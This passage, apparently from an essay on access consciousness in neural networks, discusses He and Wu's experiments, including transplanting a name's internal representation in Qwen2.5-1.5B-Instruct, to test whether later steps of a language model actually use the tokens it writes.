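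He and Wu also trained models that mixed all the modules' messages in fixed, equal proportions, so the messages did not compete. The receiving module still used the message in the same way. This is evidence against the reverse argument, because it shows that a process can make flexible use of a message that has not won a competition. But all the messages still shared one channel, so the experiment removed the competition but not the limit on how much the channel could carry.

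### Written tokens as messages

The same distinction applies to the text a language model writes. Suppose a model writes "Jeff has the football" before it gives the location, "room". A later step might use the name to look up where Jeff is, or the model might already have worked out the location, in which case the sentence adds nothing. If the model stops after writing "room", no later step uses that token. Selecting one token from many therefore does not by itself amount to a broadcast.

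Changing "Jeff" to "Bill" in the written text would show whether later steps use the name. It would not fully reproduce He and Wu's test, because the internal vectors that the model computed at "Bill" in the other text might contain "kitchen", which the printed word does not. If later steps only copied an already computed answer from those vectors, the model could appear to reason from the written name.

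He and Wu therefore transplanted the internal representation of a name in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model generated a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. The transplant raised the number of answers that gave the new name's code from the original table from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant changed, the effect depended on where the model attended when it read the table, much as the message in the smaller networks changed what the second module retrieved.

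This is better evidence of access than the fact that the model writes one token at a time, because it shows a later step using the name to find something new. But the task required the model to look up the name, and many of the answers did not change as predicted. In a long chain of thought, later steps may often not use earlier tokens this way. To establish that a written result is available in Block's sense, researchers would also need to show that the model can use it for several purposes, including ones the prompt did not set up.
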